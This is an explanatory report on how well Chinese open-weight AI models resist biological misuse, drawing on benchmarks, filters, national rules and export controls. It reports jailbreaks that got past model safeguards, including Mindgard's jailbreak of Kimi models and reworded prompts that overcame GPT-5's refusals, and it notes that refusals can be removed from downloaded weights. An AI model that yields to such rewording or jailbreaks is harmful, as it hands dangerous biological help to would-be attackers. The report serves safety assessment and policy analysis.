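Refusals can still be useful, since the models that refused more than 90% of the prompts all had rates of 1.1% or less. Among the other 27, models that refused more often tended to have higher rates (a correlation of 0.47). Quan and colleagues attribute this to capability, because models that refused some of the prompts were generally also better at writing proteins. Refusing a third of dangerous requests gives little protection if the model answers the rest well.

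CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused more than other Chinese models, but it was also probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. It could have been safer than a weaker model that answered everything, or more dangerous. CAISI's results can't show which, because they don't measure whether the answers were right.

SPIKE-Bench does not measure real harm either. Software assessed all the proteins, and the team deliberately made none of them in a laboratory. A protein that passes might be impossible to produce, fold into the wrong shape or have no effect on people. The software classified nearly all the extracted proteins as toxic (a median of 95.3% among models with a rate of at least 1%), so the final score depends mostly on plausibility. The test also covers only toxins, which do not spread from person to person, and leaves out the help with laboratory work that may matter most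 to a novice.

The newest Chinese models in the sample are DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6, and both companies have since released much stronger ones. The team tested Kimi K2 and GLM-4.6 through hosted services but ran the DeepSeek and Qwen weights itself, so the Chinese results are not perfectly comparable with one another.

### Whether a specialised filter could help

Quan and colleagues also tested ways to block the requests. Meta's Llama Guard, a general safety filter, cut Gemini 3 Flash's Functional Harmfulness Rate from 50.7% to 7.4%, but it also blocked 11.3% of a set of harmless protein requests.

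The team then built its own filter, BioSafe-Guard, from a small language model already trained on biomedical papers. It trained the filter on just 300 dangerous and 300 harmless requests, none of which appear in SPIKE-Bench. BioSafe-Guard blocked 98.9% of the benchmark's prompts and only 1.0% of the harmless ones.

That is an encouraging result for so little training, but the harmless and dangerous requests may have been unusually easy to tell apart because they came from the same protein database. Requests from real users are messier. When the team disguised the dangerous requests as legitimate research, the filter's detection rate fell to 92.0%. The filter would also need more training to recognise requests about viruses or laboratory methods.

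A host that wants to offer a Chinese open-weight model could add a filter like this at little cost. It might usefully supplement Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which has no category for biological weapons. It could also help DeepSeek, whose hosted service relies partly on a general language model to review answers. When Quan and colleagues asked five language models to judge the proteins, the best recognised only 17.5% of those that had passed every stage. Such a reviewer may detect a dangerous request but is unlikely to recognise a dangerous protein in the answer.

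### The newer models that lack a published biological test

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published their hacking tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 six days after the GLM-5.2 assessment. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) contains no biological results, and neither does the updated version of 12 August.

This gap is significant because K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 in the testers' own hacking evaluations. Both institutes had biological tests available, and the hosting arrangements that limited their work before the release should not have limited them after the weights were public. They may have tested K3 on biology without publishing the results, which would inform the two governments but not a company deciding whether to host the model.

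The published results don't cover the newest models. CAISI's biology test included GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, but Z.ai and Moonshot have both since released the weights of newer models. Developers can change refusal training considerably between versions, so the newer models could be more or less willing to answer. GLM-5.2 did better than the other Chinese models, which is somewhat encouraging, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

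### Moonshot's response to a reported jailbreak

Testers have used jailbreaks to get past the safeguards of both Chinese and Western models. Quan and colleagues reworded 50 of their prompts and found that rewording can be enough to overcome a refusal. GPT-5 had refused 97.5% of the originals, but 52.0% of the reworded prompts produced an answer that passed every stage (confidence interval 38.5% to 65.2%).

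In September 2026, the BBC reported that the security company Mindgard had got two Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said the jailbroken models would talk about any topic and suggest other harmful ones. Mindgard had not established whether the information would work in practice, according to Mint's article *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. The finding is therefore evidence about the models' safeguards, not their biological ability.

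Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard. It said it welcomed outside input "as a key pillar for building better and safer AI", according to the BBC article reprinted by Albanian Daily News as *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026).

Moonshot had been less responsive earlier. Mindgard emailed it about the problem on 27 July, wrote again about a week later and published a blog post on 12 September. *Ferramenta de IA chinesa instruiu investigadores sobre como criar armas biológicas*, a report by Portugal's public broadcaster RTP, says that Moonshot replied only after the BBC had asked it for comment, about two months after the first email.

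Timing matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Mindgard first emailed Moonshot on 27 July, the date by which Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights, so Moonshot had little or no time to act on the warning before the release. A prompt reply could still have helped Moonshot protect users of its hosted service and warn other companies that ran the model. Mindgard might have achieved more by testing K3 earlier, but outsiders had no access to the model until Moonshot launched it, eleven days before that email.

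In an email to Mindgard that it shared with the BBC, Moonshot said its model had generally shown a high refusal rate for this type of request in internal evaluations. This may well be true. Kimi K2 did far better on plain requests than on jailbreaks in Moonshot's 2025 tests, so a high refusal rate on plain requests is compatible with what Mindgard found. The statement also suggests that Moonshot has kept testing refusals since K2, though Kimi K3's model card contains no such results. News accounts of the email don't give the refusal rate or indicate whether the internal tests included jailbreaks.

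## What Chinese commitments, standards and laws ask of developers

No Chinese rule now in force clearly requires a company to test a model for biological misuse before publishing its weights. Some companies have promised something close to this, and government bodies have warned about AI and weapons knowledge since 2024. But the binding rules mostly serve other purposes, such as controlling what chatbots tell the Chinese public.

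### The Seoul commitments

The strictest promise any of these developers has made is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Most of the leading American companies signed too, and MiniMax joined later. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) counts three Chinese signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

The signatories promised to assess severe risks before deploying a frontier model and to set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

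The commitments refer to severe risks in general, so each company decides whether biological misuse needs a threshold. They make no exception for open weights. Publishing a model's weights deploys it, so a developer that took the commitments seriously would have to consider what people could do with the model after removing its refusals.

Z.ai missed the deadline and still had no published safety framework on 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the Paris summit. That was the day researchers stopped collecting evidence for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Z.ai faced no formal consequence because the commitments carry no penalty. The missing framework also makes the rest of the promise hard to check. When Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, outsiders had no threshold for judging the delay or the later release.

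A company may not stick to a framework it has published, but publication at least lets critics compare the old text with the new one. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits.

### The Chinese industry's commitments

More Chinese developers have signed domestic commitments. On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax, Baidu and Huawei.

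The companies agreed to fund dedicated safety teams and test their models rigorously, including by red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also promised better security for their data and infrastructure, more transparency and more research on the safety of advanced AI. Concordia AI's summary of these pledges mentions neither biological weapons nor open weights.

A company could therefore keep the testing pledge without testing its model on biology at all. DeepSeek published R1's weights less than a month after signing, and its later safety report described extensive testing but gave no separate results for biology.

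The commitments aren't binding, but the alliance's government partner, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying them out. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, asked for details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as references. Concordia AI took this as a sign of serious intent, and it may have been. But the reports won't help a company decide whether to host a Chinese model unless CAICT publishes them.

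The Seoul commitments put more emphasis on thresholds than the Chinese commitments do. Under the Chinese commitments, a company promises to test its models, but it does not promise to withhold the weights if it finds that a model could help a novice make a pathogen.

### Red lines and yellow lines

Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tried to fill this gap in July 2025 with the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The framework's red lines mark risks that a developer should not accept, and its yellow lines are early warnings. Together they define three zones:

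- **Green:** the developer can deploy the model with routine precautions and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer needs stronger safeguards and should control how it deploys the model.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

If a new model solved laboratory troubleshooting problems as well as specialists do, its developer might have reason to put it in the yellow zone, because a novice could use it in place of an expert. The developer would then consider the model's abilities together with who might misuse them and where the model would be available. If the developer found that the model's advice could realistically lead to a biological attack, the model would belong in the red zone.

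A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control over deployment, which is hard to reconcile with the yellow zone. A yellow result in biology should therefore count heavily against releasing the weights, unless the developer can show that its safeguards still work after users modify the model.

The framework is voluntary. Shanghai AI Lab has applied it to models from several developers, but those developers do not have to act on the results. As of June 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had not published safety frameworks of their own, so outsiders could not tell what level of risk, if any, they considered unacceptable.

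### State guidance on weapons knowledge and open models

The government's main statement on AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, first released in September 2024 and revised each September since. It comes from TC260, a committee that drafts technical standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Developers face no penalty simply for ignoring the framework. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the second version "is not a binding regulatory document", although it could preview future standards and perhaps regulations.

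In the first version, TC260 already warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Western developers raise much the same concern when they discuss uplift.

TC260 explained the danger in more detail in the 2025 version. Training data contain basic theory about such weapons, and a model can combine that theory with documents it looks up. TC260 feared that extremists could gain knowledge and practical ability this way, and that existing controls on weapons might stop working. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as more like a declaration and the second as more like an instruction manual, with over 30 measures for different stages of a model's life cycle.

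In 2024, TC260 also advised developers to screen their training data strictly and exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Two years later, Moonshot and Tencent announced that they had filtered hacking data, but no company covered here is known to have reported following TC260's advice on biological data.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists broader and more ordinary data risks, including false or biased content, unclear origins, careless labelling, deliberate tampering and defects in synthetic data. It also warns that knowledge and sensitive information remain hidden in a model's parameters and may leak if somebody coaxes or attacks the model. This warning mainly concerns data leaks and personal information, but dangerous biological knowledge can remain in published weights in the same way.

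TC260's guidance has changed most on open models. In the first version, TC260's main concern about reusing existing models was that their flaws could spread to products built on them. By the second, it was also concerned about abuse of open-source models, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In the third, it says that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safety mechanisms, and that developers cannot update or repair every copy.

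This is a fair summary of why refusal training gives limited protection against biological misuse. But in the same passage TC260 criticises closed models because their developers alone design the safety mechanisms, which outsiders can hardly audit and users cannot adjust. It does not conclude there that open models are more dangerous overall, or advise anyone to withhold weights.

TC260's proposed method for grading AI risks may also suit biology poorly. It uses three criteria: the setting in which people use a system, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Scale is a sensible criterion for harms such as a chatbot misleading millions of people, but a biological attack might need only one user. Regulators would therefore have to give the other two criteria enough weight to catch a dangerous but little-used model.

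In the preface to the third version, TC260 emphasises automated cyberattacks, the spread of digital dangers into the physical world and the possibility that AI will improve itself beyond human control. Biology is not one of these main concerns, though TC260 calls elsewhere for research into shared rules against catastrophic AI risks.

The regulator raised biology more directly that month. Wagner and Lindblad reported on 10 September that it had flagged the combination of AI and biology as a risk, alongside loss of control. Such a warning does not require developers to run tests, but it carries more weight than an academic's because the regulator can write binding rules.

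### The rules for public AI services

China's main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The regulator can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service that breaks the rules.

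A supporting security standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", including threats to state power, terrorism and violence. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive services. The list would cover a request for help with a terrorist attack using a pathogen, but it has no separate group for biological weapons.

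The standard requires providers to test whether their models refuse the questions they should. Under the 2024 version, a provider needed at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of a sample from the second. But a model could pass by refusing political questions, without being asked a difficult question about biology.

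The rules cover services offered to the public in China, so they do not apply when someone in another country downloads a model and runs it privately. They can still affect that user indirectly, because a developer that offers the same model as a chatbot in China has to make it comply. Any refusals the developer trains into the model to comply are included in the downloaded weights, but the developer's filters are not.

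China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to mention AI, but the revision "does not create new binding obligations for AI developers", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. China has preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a general AI law. Legal experts have drafted general AI laws, some of which Wagner and Lindblad covered in October 2026, but the drafts have no legal force.

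### The draft export controls

A proposal from October 2026 would for the first time require developers to get a licence before sending the weights of certain large AI models abroad. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, five biomedicine and 12 solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment, and the proposal was still a draft two days later, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm.

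A large model's core technology, including its weights, would be restricted if the model met any one of three conditions:

1. Its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of AI training.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. It ranks among the world's top ten in certain public evaluations at the time of export.

No released Chinese model was estimated to have met the first condition by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Four, including Kimi K3, met the second. More will probably follow, since Alibaba has announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

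None of these conditions measures how dangerous a model is. A small model trained heavily on pathogen research might not need a licence, while a huge model with little knowledge of biology would. The third condition includes safety rankings, so a model could be restricted because it was unusually safe. The conditions make more sense if their purpose is to protect valuable technology, and ChinaTalk places the controls on large models among those that seem to be mainly about intellectual property.

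How a restricted model reaches people abroad would matter as much as its size. This is how the ministry would treat the main cases, as the National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) explains them:

| How people abroad would get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website or API | No export licence |
| From weights that are already public | Exempt |
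| From newly published weights | Automatic licensing proposed, with details still to come |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence needed, possibly automatic |
| From weights installed on someone else's servers abroad | Licence needed |

The ministry clearly wants open releases to continue. According to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state-run Global Times, a company that qualifies for automatic licensing could export once it had registered. Wagner and Lindblad likewise described the proposal as "not the end of open weight". An automatic licence would leave officials little time to examine a model's biological abilities, even if they wanted to.

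ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public weights also gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the final rule takes effect. A rushed release leaves less time for safety testing.

One part of the announcement already applies: since 16 October, exporters have had to register any listed technology before sending it abroad. The National Law Review describes this as a filing, not an approval. Licensing technology for use abroad requires registration, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example. Publishing weights for everyone may therefore require registration too, but Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an American law firm's analysis, describes the scope of registration as unsettled.

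Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about three weeks after the requirement began. The model builds on K3, which is above the two-trillion limit, so Moonshot may have had to register it. But developers must list the recipient and the end use on the registration form, and they can't know either in advance when anyone can download the weights.

### Whether the draft covers biology

The draft covers dangerous biology and powerful AI separately. It would ban the export of certain technologies for genetically modifying pathogens, or growing them repeatedly under chosen conditions, in ways that give them new functions. The National Law Review notes that the exceptions for licensing and specific drugs in the other biomedical entries do not apply to the pathogen ban. The ministry says in an explanation reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) that the ban is meant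 to protect human health and national biosecurity.

Judging by Akin's list, none of the 23 AI entries concerns biology. The closest is a ban on certain AI technologies for generating malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The ministry says it wants to keep such technologies away from "non-state actors or malicious entities", in Global Times' translation. The same reasoning would apply to a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen, but the ministry has not extended it to that case.

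A company could in theory fall under the pathogen ban by training a specialised model on restricted methods and selling it abroad. The ban would be much harder to apply to a general chatbot that had learned from published papers. Under existing law, exporting a prohibited technology, or a restricted one without a licence, can lead to fines and criminal charges. Those penalties will matter for biological misuse only if the ministry decides that a model's abilities can themselves be a controlled biological technology.

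The draft might still improve safeguards unintentionally. A Chinese company would need an export licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, but not to serve that customer through an API. If this encourages companies to host their models themselves, their filters and monitoring will cover more users. Automatic licensing for open releases would weaken that incentive.

### What European law adds

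The European Union's AI Act requires developers to do more about biological risks than any binding Chinese rule does. It applies to Chinese companies that make models available in Europe, which can include publishing weights on a site such as Hugging Face. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. The Act exempts open-weight models from some of these requirements, unless they pose a "systemic risk".

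The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. China's draft threshold is ten times as high. Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk put the largest training runs for Chinese models at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest Chinese models would therefore be subject to Europe's strictest duties but fall below China's draft computing threshold.

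The EU's code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter names CBRN misuse as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could also order a company to withdraw a model, though this would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. Developers may also try to avoid being covered by the law. Tencent's licences for several earlier Hunyuan models excluded users in the European Union, although this does not technically prevent people there from downloading the weights.

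### An outside grade for the companies' safety practices

The Future of Life Institute has tried to measure what companies do instead of relying on what they promise. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their marks. The two areas closest to biological testing and thresholds are risk assessment and safety frameworks:

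| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

All three Chinese companies failed in risk assessment, which includes tests of dangerous capabilities and studies of how much models help people. This fits the lack of published biological capability tests in their own documents. Z.ai did slightly better overall than the other two, and the institute called it more transparent than its Chinese peers, but its grade was down from the D it had received six months earlier.

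The grades don't support a simple contrast between China and the West. Elon Musk's xAI also failed overall, and the French company Mistral came last, even though it operates under a comparatively strict legal system that includes the AI Act.

The index is only a rough guide to biosecurity. It also covers subjects such as user privacy, whistleblower protection and military contracts. The experts chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Developers of open-weight models can hardly do well on one indicator, which covers protecting safeguards from further training. On another, companies score higher if they supported a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a low grade may partly reflect disagreement with the institute's campaign.

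Companies that disclose little may also score lower than they would if their private work were counted. Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer the survey. The index did not cover Moonshot, Tencent, MiniMax or Xiaomi, and its evidence cutoff came before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 and Tencent reported its biological test of Hy4. The absence of published frameworks is a firmer finding than the difference between a D- and an F, because anyone can check whether a framework has been published.

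### Whether Chinese companies treat safety as compliance

One explanation for the poor grades is that Chinese developers see safety as obeying the government, whose binding rules mostly concern content. The Future of Life Institute wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected their regulatory environment and not "independent safety leadership". It called leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity" toward the dangers of highly advanced AI.

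Alibaba tested Qwen3Guard separately on politically sensitive content but not on biology, which offers some support for this view. Companies tend to measure what regulators will ask about, and a developer with a limited safety budget has good reason to test that first.

But some companies have done more than the known rules required. Moonshot ran a safety test of Kimi K2, Tencent ran a biological test of Hy4, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3. Officials may have privately asked for some of this.

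The government is also paying more attention to catastrophic risks. In January 2025, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that unrestrained competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a term Chinese officials use for a likely but neglected danger. A month later, a revised national emergency plan listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Concordia AI also describes an essay in which a think tank with close ties to the security authorities recommended preventing the misuse of AI in CBRN fields.

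Official documents have not consistently addressed the biological misuse of AI. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but no other CBRN misuse of AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. TC260's 2025 plan for safety standards included work on cyberattack misuse and loss of control, but Concordia AI's account of it mentions no standard for testing for biological misuse. The frameworks and the regulator's September warning contain the clearest official concern about AI and biology, but this concern has not yet led to a requirement that developers test a model or withhold its weights.

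If developers already build their safety work around official requirements, a biological test could quickly become normal once a regulator asked for it, so the idea that companies mostly follow the state is less discouraging than it sounds. An obvious place for such a test would be the "tiered governance" of open-weight models that the Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce. Officials would still have to require developers to run the test before releasing a model.

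## How capable Chinese models are in biology

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) contains some of the most detailed public scores for Chinese models in biology. The state-backed laboratory judged 18 models in seven areas of risk against the red and yellow lines of a voluntary framework it had just helped write. The eight Chinese models, two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba, all had open weights.

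The lab tested no models released after 10 July 2025, and both companies have since published much stronger ones. The scores are therefore out of date, but they show which kinds of biological work the models did well and badly, with human results for comparison. The next version, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), updated in February, doesn't replace them because it covers hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but not biology.

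### Knowing facts and fixing experiments

The lab first tested whether models could find out what was wrong with an experiment. It cited expert opinion that this skill could give novices significant uplift.

It used two main tests, BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA. BioLP-Bench has 800 cases, each a laboratory protocol with a deliberately added mistake. The model has to find the mistake that would ruin the experiment and ignore any that wouldn't matter. For example, if a protocol for growing baker's yeast set the incubator far too hot and named an unusual brand of flask, a good answer would mention only the temperature. In ProtocolQA, the model reads about an experiment that has gone wrong and picks a remedy from a list.

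The lab also tested knowledge and refusals. WMDP-Biology has 1,273 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The published version leaves out the most sensitive material. HarmfulQA has 297 openly dangerous questions, and SOSBench has 600 requests about biological hazards that are more elaborate than HarmfulQA's questions. A model should refuse both sets.

These are some of the results, in per cent:

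| Model | BioLP-Bench | ProtocolQA | WMDP-Biology | HarmfulQA refusals | SOSBench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 20.9 | 76.9 | 86.3 | 84.5 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 11.4 | 48.1 | 84.4 | 54.9 | 12.8 |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 21.6 | 57.4 | 82.2 | 41.4 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 18.9 | 63.0 | 83.4 | 35.7 | 19.0 |
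| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 8.9 | 19.4 | 73.5 | 64.0 | 12.9 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 45.1 | 64.8 | 87.7 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 44.6 | 63.9 | 83.0 | 93.6 | 87.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta, open weights) | 2.3 | 46.3 | 71.6 | 100 | 74.0 |

Every model scored higher than the experts on WMDP-Biology, so the test no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. The human baseline is also weak because it comes from only two experts, who worked without reference material. Qwen2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, scored 73.5% on WMDP-Biology but only 19.4% on ProtocolQA, about the same as guessing among five options. A small model could therefore answer many factual questions about dangerous biology and still be nearly useless to someone whose experiment had failed.

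DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score of any model on ProtocolQA, 2.1 points below the experts, but on BioLP-Bench, the other troubleshooting test, it scored less than half as much as o4-mini. One likely reason is that ProtocolQA supplies the possible answers, and recognising a good remedy is easier than noticing an error that nobody has pointed out. The lab concedes that multiple-choice questions are a poor imitation of real threats, since an attacker doesn't get a list of options.

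BioLP-Bench is probably the better guide for this reason. The best Chinese model scored 21.6% on it, a little over half the human baseline. The experts who set that baseline needed only a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and some laboratory experience, so a model could beat them without matching a specialist in dangerous pathogens.

Refusal scores also depended on whether a model reasoned before answering, which is optional in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. With reasoning, its ProtocolQA score rose from 46.3% to 63.0%, but it refused only 35.7% of the openly dangerous questions in HarmfulQA, compared with 79.1% without. Reasoning doesn't always weaken refusals, since Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused far more of the SOSBench requests when it reasoned. Alibaba's refusal training seems not to have carried over well to the model's more capable reasoning mode.

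### How the lab set its yellow lines

Shanghai AI Lab turned these results into "safety scores", on which a lower number means more danger. The score for troubleshooting is the average of a model's error rates on BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA. For the human experts this gives

(61.6% + 21.0%) ÷ 2 = 41.3%

and the lab suggested that figure as a yellow line. For DeepSeek-R1 the calculation is

(79.1% + 23.1%) ÷ 2 = 51.1%

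so R1 was about ten points on the safe side. None of the 18 models crossed the line, though o4-mini came close at about 45%.

The score for hazardous knowledge has four parts: the error rates on WMDP-Biology and on a test of predicting whether proteins are toxic, and the refusal rates on HarmfulQA and SOSBench. R1 got 88.4% on the toxicity test, so its score was

(13.7% + 11.6% + 84.5% + 50.4%) ÷ 4 ≈ 40%

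The lab set this yellow line at 55%, and R1 was well past it. All the other Chinese models had also crossed it, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning enabled had the worst score of any model, at about 21%. But by the same calculation, most of the Western models had too, the exceptions being Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score because it had less knowledge than most of the others and often refused to answer.

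This second score is hard to use for open-weight models because half of it depends on refusals, which users can remove. Removing all of R1's refusals would lower its score from about 40% to about 6% without changing what it knew. The formula is also odd for closed models, since one that answered every knowledge question correctly and refused every harmful request would get 50% and fail. The troubleshooting score doesn't count refusals, so it is a better measure of what someone gets by downloading the weights.

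The lab rated each task rather than assigning each model to a zone. Overall, it couldn't rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and it wanted detailed studies of possible threats before claiming more. It called the lines between zones a preliminary reference.

The lab also had reasons to think its scores were too low. The testers made little effort to draw out the models' best performance, left out questions with images, and gave the models no tools such as web search, though some of the supporting tests are designed for models that have them. They also had no access to the Virology Capabilities Test, a more hazardous private set of questions. The lab thought that with more effort from the testers, some of the models might already have crossed the troubleshooting line.

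*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers who publish weights should set such triggers more conservatively, because they can't monitor the model or withdraw it later. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, so one of the main Chinese developers has endorsed this principle. A developer applying it to the Shanghai tests would act before a model reached the experts' level. If the developer thought that search tools and further training could raise a model's score by ten points, it would have to treat R1's ten-point margin as zero.

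Tse and colleagues also note that the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and retrain, and they conclude that the risk from these models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This makes lone novices somewhat less of a concern, though renting access to a hosted copy would remove some of these obstacles for them.

### Concordia AI's monitoring since late 2025

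Concordia AI has kept testing models in biology since the Shanghai results came out. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform launched with a report on the third quarter of 2025 and at first covered models from 15 developers in China and elsewhere. The platform uses several of the same public tests, including BioLP-Bench and SOSBench.

The platform gives a model a capability score and a safety score in each field and combines them in a risk index. A very capable model gets a high index if it rarely refuses, but strong refusals can keep its index low. Concordia also lists each model for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most of the models on the list in late 2025 were reasoning models, which were much more capable than the others but no safer.

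The highest biology index reached by any model rose by 38% in a year. Four models now beat the human experts on BioLP-Bench, compared with two in the Shanghai tests. Concordia's examples of models at or near expert level in biology were all American: o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Safeguards were generally poor, with only 15% of the models refusing more than 80% of the SOSBench requests and 35% refusing fewer than 20%.

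The biological risk indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early in the year and then fell, while that of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. The falls were probably due to better refusals rather than weaker biology capabilities. Users can remove refusals from downloaded weights, so a lower index may not mean lower risk.

Concordia also found that open-weight and closed models generally scored about the same on capability and safety, but that open-weight models scored notably lower in biology. Concordia's summary doesn't make clear whether the lower score was for capability or safety. Chinese models may have been further behind in biology than in other fields if it was for capability, or more likely to answer hazardous questions if it was for safety.

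The platform's later results are harder to interpret. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, but in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The August headline, in the newsletter that Wagner and Lindblad write for, doesn't identify the models or the fields, so it isn't evidence that a Chinese model crossed a threshold in biology. Some of the rise may also reflect harder tests or a new way of calculating the index, because Concordia had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, less than four weeks before the August report.

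### What SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2 measured

The nonprofit SaferAI more recently evaluated GLM-5.2, a much stronger Chinese model. According to The Next Web, which relies on a TechCrunch report, SaferAI compared it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking and biology, and judged it to be a few months behind them. The Next Web gives no scores and doesn't describe the biology tasks, so it is unclear whether SaferAI tested textbook knowledge, which the Chinese models of 2025 already had, or the kind of troubleshooting they were weak at.

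GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, but this doesn't show how it would respond to a request with a stated harmful purpose. A dual-use benchmark task usually states no purpose. It might ask why a cell culture died, or which of two procedures would give a purer sample. A medical student and a poisoner could both want the answer, and the model can't tell from the wording which one is asking unless the request states a harmful purpose.

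A model could therefore accept every dual-use task and still refuse every openly malicious request. GLM-5.2 came fairly close to this in CAISI's hacking tests. SaferAI's result shows that GLM-5.2 will help with technical work that could be misused, as long as the user doesn't say why they want it.

Refusals can also distort the comparison with American models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. If it also refused many of the biology tasks, and the testers counted those refusals as failures, its score would understate its ability and make the gap between it and GLM-5.2 look smaller than it is. GLM-5.2's own score isn't affected, because it attempted every task.

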